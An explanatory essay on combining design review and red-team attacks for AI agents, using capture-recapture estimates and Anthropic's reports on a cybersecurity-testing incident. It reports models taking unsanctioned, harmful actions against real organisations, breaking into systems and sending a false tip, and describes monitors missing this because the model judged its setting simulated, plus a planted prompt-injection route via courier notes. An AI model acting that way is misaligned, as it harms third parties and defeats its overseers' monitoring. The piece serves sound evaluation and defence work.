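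Checking the connection would not always have been enough. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in its cybersecurity tests, which was then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Those tests and Anthropic's live-website evaluations both depended on a model with internet access staying within its task. When two organisations share an assumption, neither one's tests are likely to reveal that it is wrong.

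Anthropic says that its testing before release did not anticipate the break-ins. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. When it built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The models always said first that they were in a simulation, which was true this time, so the rates may not carry over to real systems. Even so, testers attacking a model don't need thousands of attempts to find a failure this common, but someone has to think of the situation first, and a team-based review is supposed to help with that.

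That is the best argument in this case for having reviewers, but it is weakened by the fact that Anthropic designed the exercise after it knew what had happened. A team working in the spring might have listed these assumptions among fifty doubtful ones about the evaluations, and nobody can say how many would have been false alarms or whether the company would have acted on the right ones. The dates also limit what Anthropic could have learned from its own incidents. It began reviewing its records and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, as it reported a week later. Claude had sent the false tip five days before the halt, in a different kind of evaluation.

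### How much does a second search add?

Anthropic found the break-ins by searching transcripts, the records of what its models did. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This result is less reassuring the more likely the two searches were to miss the same things.

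Suppose two teams each find 60% of a system's flaws. If they work independently, in the sense that a flaw missed by one is no harder than average for the other, the second team finds 60% of the 40% that the first team missed. Together they find:

1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.84, or 84%

If the teams share every blind spot, they still find only 60% together, and the shop pays for a second or third team that finds nothing new. If the teams are independent, adding a third would raise the total to about 94%.

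Testers' skill does not remove a blind spot created by their instructions. If the shop hired a second group of testers and gave them the same information, that staff check large refunds, both groups would count the $900 requests as failed attacks. Running the same automated attacker twice has a similar drawback, especially if training has made its attacks less varied. The shop might gain more by giving the second group different instructions than by hiring more skilled testers.

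In practice nobody knows that a team has found 60% of the flaws, because nobody knows the total. Biologists face the same difficulty when they count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If most of the second batch already have marks, the population is probably small. This method is called capture-recapture, and its simplest formula is:

estimated total = (number in first catch × number in second catch) / number in both

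If one team of testers finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15 flaws, or two-thirds. If its 20 flaws are also two-thirds of all the flaws, the total is 30. The teams found 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain unfound.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Several inspectors read the same document and list its defects, and the overlap between their lists helps the organisation decide whether to inspect it again. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared such estimates with inspections of real requirements documents.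 The estimates tended to be too low and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also reports that the method underestimates the remaining faults, because software work does not fully meet its assumptions.

The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, and this assumption causes the most trouble. Suppose the refund agent has 40 flaws, and each team finds 90% of the 20 easy ones and 10% of the 20 hard ones. Each team will then find about 20 flaws, with about 16 in common, and the formula will give a total of about 24. The teams would conclude that they had found almost everything, when about 16 flaws remained, nearly all of them hard. Briand and colleagues recommend a more elaborate formula that allows some defects to be harder to detect than others.

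Even if every assumption held, an estimate of five unseen flaws would be rough. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer a range to a single number. For the example of lists of 20 and 15 flaws with 10 in common, a standard approximation gives a 95% range for the total from the 25 already found to about 36, so anywhere from none to about 11 could still be unseen.

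The formula can also give a total that is far too high when the two teams look in different places. If the shop's testers found 20 flaws, its reviewers found 15, and only one was on both lists, the estimate would be 300. With no overlap, the formula would give no estimate. The method therefore suits two groups of testers with the same task, or two review teams, but not one group of each kind. The groups should also work without talking to each other, on a system that nobody repairs in the meantime. They should agree beforehand on what counts as one flaw, because the shop's 12 successful emails might expose 12 weaknesses or only one.

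Overlap between searches can be falsely reassuring, as Anthropic's searches show. Finding all four known incidents again would give an estimated total of four, with none unseen, but this estimate is unreliable because the sample is tiny and the searches were not independent. Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it designed the wider search, and it used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged. In Anthropic's tests, some new monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The wider search is still good evidence against a large number of similar break-ins, but weaker evidence against a few that Claude would tend to excuse.

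### How each practice can feed the other

A review can set the threat model for attack tests, as Majumdar and colleagues propose. The shop's reviewers might notice that the agent also reads text from couriers, whose delivery notes appear in the order record. A courier with a friend among the customers could plant an instruction in a note, and testers who had only thought about emails would not have tried that.

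Attacks can in turn test what the reviewers believe. Suppose the plan assumes that the agent will never refund more than a customer paid, and the reviewers rated this as supported because the agent's instructions forbid it. If the testers get the agent to break this rule three times in 1,000 attempts, the reviewers have to change their rating. If all 1,000 attempts fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below about 0.3%. The reviewers can then ask whether the shop could tolerate that rate, given how many emails it receives.

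The rules that Anthropic introduced in August for outside cybersecurity evaluators combine both kinds of red teaming. Evaluators should confirm that each task has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task often looks for another way to complete it, perhaps outside the permitted scope. A reviewer could raise that point without running anything. Evaluators should also have the model try to escape from the test environment under close supervision before the evaluation begins, which is an attack on the assumption that the environment is sealed. They should tell the model not to access the internet rather than that it has no access, which may turn out to be false.

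Working together makes the teams less independent. If the shop's testers attack only what the reviewers have listed, anything the reviewers overlook will go untested, and the second search will add less. The shop could ask each group to write down its concerns before they meet, and keep perhaps a fifth of the testers' time for attacks outside the agreed threat model. After that, the groups should share everything. If the shop later raises the agent's own limit from $200 to $500, the testers can rerun their emails overnight while the reviewers check which of their earlier conclusions depended on the lower limit.
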